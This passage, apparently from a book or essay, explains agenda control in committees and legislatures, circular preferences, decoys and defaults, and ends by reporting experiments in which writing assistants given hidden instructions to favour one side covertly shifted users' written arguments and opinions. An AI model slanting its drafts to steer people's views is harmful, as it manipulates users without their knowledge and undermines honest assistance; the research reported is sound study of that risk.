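In the 1970s, two members of a real flying club tried much the same thing as the invented landlord and clerk. The club had to choose its fleet of aircraft. Charles Plott, an economist, and Michael Levine, a lawyer, had their own views about which planes it should own and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) recall that earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly about those and were to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine designed an agenda to lead the club to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. They had first described the case in a 1977 law review article.

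Their method relied on votes between groups of options rather than between two complete fleets. Suppose nine members can buy small planes, large planes or a mixture. Four rank small planes first, three rank large planes first, and all seven rank the mixture second. The other two rank the mixture first and small planes second. The mixture beats small planes by 5 to 4 and large planes by 6 to 3, so it is a Condorcet winner, and members voting sincerely would choose it if they compared the fleets two at a time.

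Now suppose the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size. If each member votes for the answer that includes their favourite fleet, "the same size" wins by 7 to 2. Small planes then beat large ones by 6 to 3, and the mixture has lost without a direct vote between it and small planes.

The chair's plan depends on how members handle a question that doesn't name a complete fleet. If they all voted to avoid the fleet they liked least, all nine would reject "the same size", because that answer leaves open both small planes and large ones. The plan fails if three of the seven vote this way. Plott and Levine therefore assumed that voters follow different rules, each with some probability, and calculated which result an agenda was likely to produce.

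After testing the model on laboratory committees, the researchers concluded that the club's decision, made at a single meeting, "cannot be dismissed as accidental". But a follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), notes that the effect was clear only in experiments that severely restricted conversation. Members who can talk before the vote may notice that most of them would accept the mixture.

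Committees can also behave more predictably than McKelvey's theorem might suggest when nobody controls the agenda. In Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), five-member committees chose a point on a two-dimensional board, and the researchers paid each member according to the point chosen. When one point could beat every other, it predicted the results better than any rival theory they tested. When no such point existed, the results were still less scattered than some theories implied. Committees playing for high stakes behaved quite differently from those playing for low stakes, so experiments that pay participants little may be a poor guide to politics.

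Restricting who can propose makes more outcomes stable. Under majority rule, a policy is unstable if any majority prefers another. If only one member can propose changes, the policy is unstable only if that member also prefers the alternative. In *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) ran committees under majority rule and a closed rule, and the stable outcomes predicted the choices fairly well under both.

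### One issue at a time

Legislatures restrict proposals in a similar way when they divide their work among committees. Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) showed how this can produce stability where majority preferences alone would not. Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed the idea further in a 1981 article.

In the town council example, Adams wants (0, 0), Brown wants (4, 0) and Clark wants (2, 3), where the numbers are changes in spending on schools and roads, in millions. Suppose a schools committee may propose only a school budget, a roads committee may propose only a road budget, and amendments must stay within the same subject. The median position on each subject is 2 million more for schools and no change for roads, so the council ends up at (2, 0).

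No permitted proposal can then succeed. If someone proposes a school increase of 1 million instead of 2 million, Brown and Clark vote against it. If someone proposes 1 million more for roads, Adams and Brown vote against it. But Adams and Clark both prefer (1, 1) to (2, 0), and they would pass it if the rule about subjects let them change both budgets in one motion.

Shepsle called such a result a *structure-induced equilibrium*. It depends on rules that divide members into committees, divide subjects among the committees, and limit the amendments other members can make. He thought the idea applied to many organisations besides legislatures.

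The political scientist William Riker objected in 1980 that people also choose their rules. If Adams and Clark know that the rule about subjects keeps them from getting (1, 1), they can vote to suspend it. Preferences about policies then become preferences about procedures, and majorities may cycle over procedures too. Cox and McCubbins, in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, regard this as the most important criticism of Shepsle's approach. Rules can still create stability if changing them is slow or needs more than a simple majority, or if members value the rules for future decisions. In those cases, we need to explain why a majority puts up with them.

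### Keeping the gates closed

Congressional committees have long had a reputation for burying bills. Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar, called them "dim dungeons of silence" in 1885. Whether a committee wants to bury a bill depends partly on what the other members can do to it once it leaves the committee. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this problem in 1983.

Suppose a school committee wants a budget of 180 and the median member of the whole council wants 100. Under an open rule, the council will amend any school bill to 100, so the committee sends a bill forward only if it prefers 100 to the fallback. Under a closed rule, the committee can make the same take-it-or-leave-it offer as the superintendent. The last column of the table shows another case, in which the council can amend freely but the committee can veto the final version.

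| Fallback | Open rule | Closed rule | Open rule, then committee veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 200 | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| 280 | 100 | 180 | 100 |

The median member does much better under an open rule when the fallback is 40, but when it is 200, the open rule gives her the worst result of the three. Both she and the committee prefer 180 to 200, but the committee won't propose a cut because the council would then reduce the budget to 100. If the committee failed to foresee this and proposed the cut, it would end up 80 away from what it wants instead of 20.

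If the committee can veto the final outcome, it has nothing to fear from a vote. With a fallback of 200, it will accept anything from 160 to 200, so the council passes 160. The committee is no worse off than under the fallback, and the median member is 40 closer to her ideal. The power to keep a matter off the floor can therefore be worse for the median member than an ordinary veto, and no better for the committee.

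### A second chance at the bill

Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that committees in Congress get their power mainly from a veto late in the process. A committee that can only block or release bills can stop changes it dislikes, but it can't secure the ones it wants, because other members can rewrite a bill once it is released. Members can also take a bill away from its committee, which in the House of Representatives requires 218 signatures on a *discharge petition*. Yet members seldom did this, and they often voted down amendments that most of them seemed to like. Other scholars explained this as deference, with each committee leaving the others alone in return for the same treatment. Shepsle and Weingast thought that members had too many good reasons to break such a bargain.

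The council example illustrates their explanation. Suppose Clark alone is the committee and the fallback is (1, 1.5). Clark proposes (2, 1.5), and Adams considers two possible amendments. The table gives each policy's distance from each member's ideal.

| Policy | Adams | Brown | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback (1, 1.5) | 1.80 | 3.35 | 1.80 |
| Clark's bill (2, 1.5) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Large amendment (1.7, 0) | 1.70 | 2.30 | 3.01 |
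| Small amendment (2, 1.3) | 2.39 | 2.39 | 1.70 |

Adams and Brown both prefer the large amendment to Clark's bill and to the fallback. If Clark has no final veto, they will pass the amendment and leave him much worse off than before. Clark can foresee this, so he will keep his bill from reaching a vote, even though he and Brown would both gain from it.

If Clark has a late veto, he will use it against the large amendment. Passing that amendment would then lead to the fallback, which Brown likes least. Brown therefore votes with Clark to defeat the amendment and avoid a veto, though a spectator might think he was deferring to the committee.

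The small amendment still passes, because Clark prefers it to the fallback and the others know he won't veto it. A late veto thus lets the committee safely allow a bill to reach a vote, but the bill may still be amended.

Adams may propose the large amendment anyway, because he prefers the fallback to Clark's bill. Brown may find it hard to explain to voters why he opposed a change they wanted. If Brown feels he has to support the amendment, it passes, Clark vetoes the bill, and Adams keeps the fallback. Political scientists call such an amendment a *killer amendment*.

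Shepsle and Weingast traced the late veto in Congress to the conference committee. When the House and Senate passed different versions of an important bill, each chamber sent a delegation to negotiate a single text, and a majority of each delegation had to sign it. Both chambers then voted on that text and could not amend it. A committee whose members dominated its chamber's delegation could block the bill by refusing to sign, and it also had some freedom to rewrite the bill.

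Committees dominated these delegations. In the conferences of 1981 to 1983, a member from outside the Appropriations Committees helped to negotiate an appropriations bill only once. For bills from other committees, outsiders made up less than 1 per cent of the House delegates and about 1 per cent of the Senate's. In a sample of 27 such conferences, most of the delegates came from the subcommittee that had handled the bill.

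The argument also implies that an election can change a chamber without changing policy, as long as the committee's preferences stay the same. Replacing the committee's members could have more effect than replacing everyone else. Shepsle and Weingast cite an earlier study by Weingast and Mark Moran, which found that the Federal Trade Commission changed direction in the 1970s after a large turnover on its Senate oversight committee, with no similar change in the House.

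### A majority that can take the matter back

Keith Krehbiel denied that committees had ever had a veto that their chambers couldn't get around. In *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987), he argued that the parent chamber tightly constrains its committees, while Shepsle and Weingast defended their model.

Shepsle and Weingast's own account of the procedure partly supports Krehbiel. As many as three-quarters of public laws never went to conference, though nearly all major bills did. A chamber could avoid a conference by accepting the other chamber's version, and the Speaker of the House had some discretion over whom to appoint. Shepsle and Weingast admitted that no explicit rule required the Speaker to choose committee members. Their count of delegates shows who could veto a bill, but not how long a determined majority would have tolerated a veto.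 Congress now settles most differences without a conference, so committees presumably get less power from conferences than they did.

A majority can also change the committee that controls its agenda, although this may be difficult. In January 1961, the House voted 217 to 212 to enlarge its Rules Committee, whose chairman, Howard Smith of Virginia, had kept liberal bills from the floor. Smith remained chairman and still had considerable power over the agenda.

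A bill that leaders keep from a vote may still pass easily if it reaches one, as a more recent case shows. In November 2025, a discharge petition reached 218 signatures and forced a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. House leaders had resisted the petition for months. The House passed the bill by 427 to 1, and it became law within days. Evidently, some members who hadn't wanted a vote didn't want to be seen voting no. Shepsle and Weingast's theory allows for this, since a discharge petition can succeed when nobody is willing to use a veto later.

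### Buying expertise with a closed rule

A majority that can take back control from a committee may have reasons not to. According to *A Rationale for Restrictive Rules*, a Caltech working paper, members of Congress often claim to dislike limits on their amendments, yet they regularly vote for such limits. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) proposed that members accept these limits in exchange for information.

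Suppose the schools are equally likely to need 80 or 120 next year. The council wants to spend exactly what they need, and the school committee wants to spend 10 more. The fallback budget is 100. The committee can find out what the schools need, but it dislikes the effort as much as having the budget 15 further from what it wants.

| | Budget if need is 80 | Budget if need is 120 | Council's average miss | Committee's average miss |
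|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Study, open rule | 80 | 120 | 0 | 10 |
| Study, closed rule | 90 | 130 | 10 | 0 |

Under an open rule, the council can amend the committee's proposal, so it would use the committee's findings to set the budget it wants. The committee would gain only 10 from a study that costs it 15, so it doesn't do one, and the council's budget misses the need by 20. Under a closed rule, the committee gains 20 from the study, so it does one, and the budget misses by only 10. The council does better by giving up its right to amend, even though the committee takes some of the benefit for itself.

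This works only if the committee's aims are close enough to the council's. If the committee wanted 30 more than the schools needed, it would propose 140 when the need was 120 and keep the fallback when the need was 80. Either way, the result would be 20 away from what the schools needed, as it is without a study. The case for a closed rule is also weaker if the council can get the information elsewhere. Shepsle and Weingast pointed out that lobbyists and a larger congressional staff had reduced the committees' advantage.

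Having several informed advisers can make a closed rule unnecessary. In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, Krishna and Morgan show that when committee members disagree, an open rule can give the legislature all the information it needs, while a closed rule always wastes some. When the members share a bias, a closed rule conveys more information, and this gain outweighs what the legislature loses from the committee's bias.

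A majority may grant a closed rule even when the committee has no special knowledge. Banks (1999), in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, studied a legislature that sees the bill before deciding whether to allow amendments. When there is more than one issue, the legislature almost always chooses the closed rule. Suppose open debate in the council would lead to (2, 0). Clark can propose (1, 1) instead, and Adams will join him in barring amendments, since both prefer (1, 1). A vote for a closed rule may therefore only mean that the committee wrote a bill to suit a particular majority, so it isn't evidence that the majority trusts the committee's expertise.

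### Parties as gatekeepers

Ministers and party leaders can also act as gatekeepers. Shepsle and Weingast note that in Britain the same group of ministers controls the agenda in both chambers, and that British committees lack the late veto they attributed to American ones. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that the majority party plays a similar role in the US House. On their account, its leaders can rarely dictate how members vote, but they can prevent votes on bills that would split the party.

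Cox and McCubbins measured this with the *roll rate*, which is how often a bill passes even though most of a party's members vote against it. Over more than a century of votes on final passage, this rarely happened to the majority party but often happened to the minority.

Krehbiel replied that a majority party would have the lower roll rate even if parties had no control over the agenda. Imagine nine legislators with ideal points at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The three lowest belong to the minority party and the other six to the majority. Every bill ends up at 50, the median, and the fallback is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Most of the minority will vote against the bill whenever the fallback is below 50, so its roll rate is 50 per cent. Most of the majority will vote against it only when the fallback is between 50 and 70, so its roll rate is 20 per cent.

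If the majority party's leaders kept those bills off the floor, the party's rate would fall to zero. Evidence of gatekeeping must therefore come from how far the rate falls below what it would be in a legislature without parties, and not just from the gap between the two parties. That baseline is difficult to establish because it depends on where the fallbacks lie. Gatekeeping still matters, because each blocked bill in the example would have moved policy towards what five of the nine legislators want.

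### The dispute over arbitrary majorities

Riker drew a much broader conclusion from the theory, arguing in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the result of a vote can't express the will of the people. Different voting methods and agendas can produce different winners from the same preferences, and strategic voting hides those preferences. Someone who sees only the winner can't tell whether it reflects a stable majority or manipulation. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove officials.

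In 1981, Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures were so stable if voting cycles were so common. He thought vote trading among members explained much of the stability. This stability is a problem for anyone who expects constant disorder, but less so for Riker, because a gatekeeper can also make outcomes stable by blocking every alternative.

Gerry Mackie attacked Riker's argument more directly in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He reexamined Riker's historical examples and argued that the evidence for cycles in them was weak or mistaken. If cycles are rare, a stable majority preference usually exists, and it makes sense to ask whether a vote followed it. But agenda control can still defeat what a stable majority wants, as in the school budget and aircraft fleet examples.

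One disputed example is a 1956 bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation. The House adopted the amendment 225 to 192 and then defeated the amended bill 224 to 194.

Riker saw a cycle here. The amended bill beat the original, and the fallback of no federal aid beat the amended bill. He believed the original would have beaten the fallback, because some Southern Democrats wanted the money but would not accept Powell's condition. On this view, opponents of federal aid used a killer amendment to defeat a bill that had majority support.

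The House never held a vote between the original bill and no aid. If the same 418 members had voted, the original bill would have needed 210 votes, 16 more than the amended one received. It could have gained Southern votes, but it might also have lost members who refused to pay for segregated schools. The recorded votes also don't show members' motives. A Republican who supported the amendment and then opposed the bill may have been trying to defeat it, or may have sincerely opposed both segregation and federal aid.

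Mackie rejected Riker's reading, and John Gilmour concluded in a 2001 article on the Powell amendment that the bill would have failed even without it. If so, there was no cycle, because the option of no federal aid would have beaten both versions of the bill. Powell's amendment would then have put members on record about segregation without changing whether schools received aid.

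## When a single person can be steered by a menu

The three housemates formed a cycle because they ranked the repairs differently. A person choosing alone avoids a cycle if her preferences are *transitive*, meaning that whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

Suppose a clerk leads her from one option to the next, and she accepts each because she prefers it to the one before. Because her preferences are transitive, she prefers the last option to the first. The path can't lead back to its start, since she would have to prefer the first option to itself. Unlike the council's path of reflected budgets, it also can't end somewhere worse than where it began.

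The clerk gains no power from setting the order of the comparisons either. If every option comes up and the person choosing always keeps the better of two, her favourite wins the first time it appears and nothing replaces it. This is true whether the options differ on one issue or on twenty, so McKelvey's theorem doesn't apply to her.

The single-offer model does apply, since the mayor ended up with 160 although her preferences were consistent.

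### One person as a committee

Many choices involve several attributes, and one person making such a choice can behave rather like the housemates. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by many criteria will sometimes have circular preferences. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), participants in his experiment compared possible partners two at a time, and each partner fell short on a different one of three attributes.

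Suppose the partners rank like this:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | best | worst | second |
| Noah | second | best | worst |
| Otto | worst | second | best |

Someone who always chooses the partner who is better on two attributes will choose Max over Noah, Noah over Otto, and Otto over Max. The choices of 17 of May's 62 students formed a cycle, all in the same direction. But each student made each comparison only once, so a single careless answer might have produced a cycle.

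In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) described another sensible rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates score within 3 points of each other, he hires the more experienced one. Suppose Ruth scores 120 and has six years' experience, Sam scores 123 and has four, and Tara scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Ruth to Sam and Sam to Tara because of their greater experience, but he prefers Tara to Ruth because Tara scored 6 points higher.

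If the employer compares two candidates and then compares the winner with the third, whoever arranges the interviews can get any candidate hired by saving that one for last, as with the housemates' sincere votes. The employer's rule doesn't tell him what to do if he sees all three together, so this power depends on his comparing them in pairs.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The riskiest paid $5.00 with a probability of 7 in 24, and the safest paid $4.00 with a probability of 11 in 24. From each gamble to the next safest, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as slices of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

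He invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a first session and kept the eight who seemed likely to form cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One student's choices looked like this:

| Gamble offered | Alternative | How often the student took the offered gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $4.25, 10 in 24 | $4.00, 11 in 24 | 85% |
| $4.50, 9 in 24 | $4.25, 10 in 24 | 80% |
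| $4.75, 8 in 24 | $4.50, 9 in 24 | 85% |
| $5.00, 7 in 24 | $4.75, 8 in 24 | 75% |
| $5.00, 7 in 24 | $4.00, 11 in 24 | 15% |

A proposer who wanted this student to hold the riskiest gamble could offer it directly in exchange for the safest, but the student would accept only 15 per cent of the time. If the proposer instead offered the gambles one step at a time, and the student's answers were independent, the student would accept all four offers 43 per cent of the time and end up with a gamble worth a fifth less on average than the first.

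Six of the eight students produced cycles when Tversky took each student's majority choice for each pair, and five of the six were statistically significant. One student explained that he took the higher prize when two gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences circular, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

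The spacing of the options affected how often the circular pattern appeared. Tversky gave 36 other students a short test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in prize money were smaller. A proposer who wants to use a cycle therefore has to fit the size of the steps to the particular chooser.

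In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between imaginary college applicants, who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He used each student's first answers to estimate how large a gap in ability had to be before it decided their choice. He then designed new applicants around that threshold for the 15 students who had seemed to follow such a rule. When they returned about two weeks later, 31 per cent of their choices among three applicants were circular, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from consistent students who sometimes gave stray answers.

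Tversky also suggested that the layout of a menu affects how people compare the options. If someone gives each option a separate overall score, her choices can't form a cycle, because the scores put the options in a single order. If she instead compares the options attribute by attribute and adds up the advantages, her choices can form a cycle unless special conditions hold. With three or more attributes, for example, a difference twice as large must always count twice as much.

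He expected people to score each option separately when they see the options one at a time, and to compare options by attribute when they see one attribute at a time. In a political campaign, voters would score each candidate separately if each gave a speech on all the issues, and would compare candidates issue by issue if they all answered the same question in turn. His experiments didn't test this directly, but the possibility gives a proposer another reason to care about how the options are presented.

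### Preferences that change from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that choices that seem to form a cycle usually don't show inconsistent preferences. In their example, a student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two out of three places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

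The adviser always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, although her choices look like a cycle. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first and the coffee shop last. On Wednesdays she ranks the library first and the alumni centre last, and on Fridays she ranks the coffee shop first and the library last. These rankings have the same pattern as the three housemates' rankings, so counting her choices over several weeks produces the same kind of majority cycle.

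If someone's preferences vary but are consistent at each moment, the share of the time she picks A over C must be at least her share for A over B plus her share for B over C, minus 1. Suppose she prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent of the time. Each preference is absent 10 per cent of the time, so she holds both at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever she holds both she must prefer A to C. If she picks A over C only 70 per cent of the time, changes from one consistent set of preferences to another can't explain her choices. The adviser just meets the condition, because two-thirds plus two-thirds minus 1 is one-third.

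The student in the table didn't quite meet the condition. The student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 45 per cent of the time, and the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one 85 per cent of the time. The student should therefore have chosen the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 30 per cent of the time, or in six of 20 choices, but did so in only three. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance could easily produce deviations like this one. By their test, only one of Tversky's eight students clearly broke the condition.

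They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and two extra sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices, and only one student broke the condition significantly. Of 107 earlier datasets that pooled many people's answers, including May's, four broke it, about as many as expected by chance.

To a proposer, however, it may not matter whether preferences are circular or just change over time. Suppose that Jim and his adviser have a standing arrangement to meet at the alumni centre, and she will change it whenever he suggests a place she likes better that day. On a Wednesday she agrees to move to the coffee shop, on the next Monday to the library, and on that Friday back to the alumni centre. She has gone through a full cycle, even though each choice was consistent with her preferences that day. The proof at the start of the section therefore also requires her preferences to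 stay the same while he makes his offers. If they change, the person who decides when to ask has some of the power of a person who sets the order of votes in a committee.

### How many people really have circular preferences

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) tried to distinguish circular preferences from noise by how long people take to answer. People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference, and they make more stray choices when nearly indifferent. If stray choices caused the cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow decision.

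The researchers reanalysed two existing sets of lottery choices. In one, the average participant showed about 20 cycles out of a possible 95, and just over half of those cycles consisted entirely of decisions faster than that person's median. In the other, the average was 47 out of a possible 306, and 90 per cent of the cycles consisted entirely of fast decisions. This count doesn't rule out someone like Jim's adviser, who could answer at once every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then used a stricter method, which they say excludes changing preferences as well as stray choices, and still found a substantial number of cycles. In the most common kind, which resembles the one in the table, people accept a series of small trade-offs that they would reject as a single large one.

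Other recent analyses suggest that a minority of people do have circular preferences. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (*Violations of transitive preference*, 2024) reviewed four replications of Tversky's lottery experiment. For about a quarter of the participants, earlier researchers had found strong evidence that their preferences were not consistent at every moment. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, 2007) had also retested Tversky's design and found few people with circular preferences.

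Cycles become more common when researchers design the options to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes, in dollars:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Anyone who picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), although all three pay $5 on average. With specially designed lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. This shows how far a skilled proposer could steer someone's choices, but not how often people meet such menus by accident.

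### Adding an option nobody needs

A proposer can also influence a choice by adding an option he doesn't expect the chooser to take. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this *decoy effect* in 1982. Suppose one flat costs $1,000 a month and is 40 minutes from work, while another costs $1,400 and is 15 minutes away. A letting agent who wants to fill the second flat also shows a third, which costs $1,500 and is 20 minutes away. The third flat is worse than the second on both counts, but it is closer to work than the first. In their experiments, adding an option like this made people more likely to choose the one that was clearly better than it.

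Itamar Simonson described the related *compromise effect* in 1989, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. In a well-known example that he published with Tversky in 1992, people chose between cameras at different prices:

| Camera | Share with two cameras on offer | Share with three on offer |
|---|---|---|
| $170 | 50% | 22% |
| $240 | 50% | 57% |
| $470 | not offered | 21% |

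When the $470 camera was added, the $170 camera lost more than half its buyers. Its share should have stayed at 50 per cent if everyone had single-peaked preferences along the range from cheap and simple to expensive and advanced. Anyone who preferred the $170 camera to the $240 one would then also have preferred it to the $470 one.

The buyers may still have been rational. Somebody who knows little about cameras may take the range on offer as a hint about what other people buy, and decide that $170 is unusually cheap. By choosing the range, the seller also supplies that hint. A buyer who already knew how she ranked the three cameras would have no reason to change her mind.

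Attempts to repeat the decoy effect have had mixed results. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it appeared when experimenters described the options in numbers, as with the flats, but seldom when people looked at pictures or tried the products. Most of the many attempts by Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn failed. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people have no strong preference already and can easily see that the decoy is worse. If they are right, a proposer's decoys work best on undecided people who are comparing a few clear numbers.

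### Options that nobody considers

So far, the chooser has looked at everything on the menu, but she may look at only part of a long one. Economists and marketing researchers call the options she actually weighs her *consideration set*. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay studied a person with consistent preferences who picks the best option in her consideration set, even if the menu has a better one she didn't consider.

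Some researchers assume that if a person hasn't noticed an option, removing it doesn't change which other options she notices. This lets an observer work out some of her preferences. Suppose a woman looking at flats picks a small one by the river. The agent then removes a large riverside flat from the list, and she picks one in the centre instead. If she hadn't noticed the large flat, removing it wouldn't have changed her choice. So she must have noticed it, and since she still chose the small riverside flat when both were listed, she prefers it to the large one.

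Her choices look inconsistent, because she took the small riverside flat from the list of three and the central flat when the large riverside one was left off. She may have preferred the small flat both times but overlooked it on the shorter list, perhaps because the large flat was no longer there to draw her attention to the riverside listings. A proposer can therefore change her choice by changing what she notices, even if her preferences stay the same.

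If the superintendent offers the mayor only 160 and she accepts, the record of her decisions won't show that she wanted 100. The record would look just as favourable to him if 100 had appeared on page 40 of an appendix and she had missed it. How often people accept a proposer's offers therefore can't show whether he offered what they wanted. Careful reading would have helped the mayor only if 100 was in the appendix.

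### Preselected options

A proposer can also preselect an option that the chooser gets if she does nothing, so that he in effect sets the fallback as well as the menu. If she notices the preselection, can change it without effort, and has settled preferences, it shouldn't affect her choice. If changing it takes some effort, even a careful person will leave it alone when it is close enough to what she wants. For example, if the effort bothers the mayor as much as a budget 5 away from her ideal of 100, she will keep any preselected budget from 95 to 105.

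Preselecting an option seems to affect choices more than the small effort of switching would explain. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that is like raising the share of people who choose an option from 50 to 75 per cent. The results varied widely, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding that preselecting an option made people less likely to choose it. The effect was stronger when people took the preselected option as a recommendation or as the status quo. Even a careful person might reasonably follow a recommendation from someone she trusts.

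Averages like this one may be too high, because journals more readily publish studies that find an effect. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.43 across more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. They also found signs of this publication bias in the data. Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted the same data for the bias and got an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. On the same conversion as before, an effect of 0.43 would raise a 50 per cent share to about 67 per cent, while 0.04 would raise it to less than 52 per cent.

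Maier and colleagues' result covers nudges in general, including reminders and information labels as well as preselected options. They also found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. Their figure doesn't show that preselection has no effect, but 0.68 is also hard to rely on as an estimate for a new case.

### What careful choosing can prevent

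A careful person with settled preferences can protect herself against some of these methods by comparing the whole menu. She can ignore a decoy, change a preselected option and recognise that four small steps have taken her somewhere she wouldn't have gone directly. A proposer can use the order of the offers against her only if her preferences are circular or change between offers. Decoys and middle options work only if her ranking depends on the menu, or if she doesn't know enough to have a ranking and takes the menu as advice.

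Being careful does not protect her in this way against a take-it-or-leave-it offer that is barely better than a poor fallback. It also doesn't protect her when the menu leaves out everything she would like better, unless she can add an option of her own and thinks of one that was left out.

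## What has been measured when AI drafts the options

The three replies in the woman's email program came from a *drafting AI*, a system that writes replies, plans or other options for a person to choose from. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Most of them can edit or delete a draft, so formally they work under an open rule. Several experiments have tested how well this freedom protects writers when the suggestions favor one side.

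### Suggestions with a slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant running on GPT-3, an early *language model* (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word). Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, and the writer could accept it word by word, ask for a different one or keep typing.

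The researchers added hidden instructions to the model's input so that it argued for social media in one group and against it in the other. They repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to follow writers who argued the opposite. The model took the intended side in 86 per cent of the complete sentences it suggested.

In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media was good for society and 38 per cent that it was bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad.

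Each assistant shifted participants' opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for their writing. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group.

The email example left open whether people edit their drafts. In this experiment, participants wrote an average of 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Most of the rest were sentences that the writer started and the assistant finished. About one writer in four accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. So the assistant influenced people who were using their right to amend, though they may not have used it on every sentence they would have wanted to change.

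Haste explains part of the result. The assistant's slant affected people who finished in under 160 seconds about twice as much as those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers had plenty of time to write five sentences, and their posts still leaned clearly towards the assistant's side.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent denied that the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed. Most also believed it hadn't influenced their argument.

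Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so the effect may be close to the most such an assistant could achieve in a few minutes. To avoid committing people to a position, they didn't ask for opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not measure how each person's opinion changed.

"Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues" (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, both described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some unaided and others with suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests. Those who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's view on a five-point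 scale than the control group. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions some weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Some participants received suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards that slant, and the control group's didn't change.

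In this experiment, the researchers also told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others straight after they had finished writing. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

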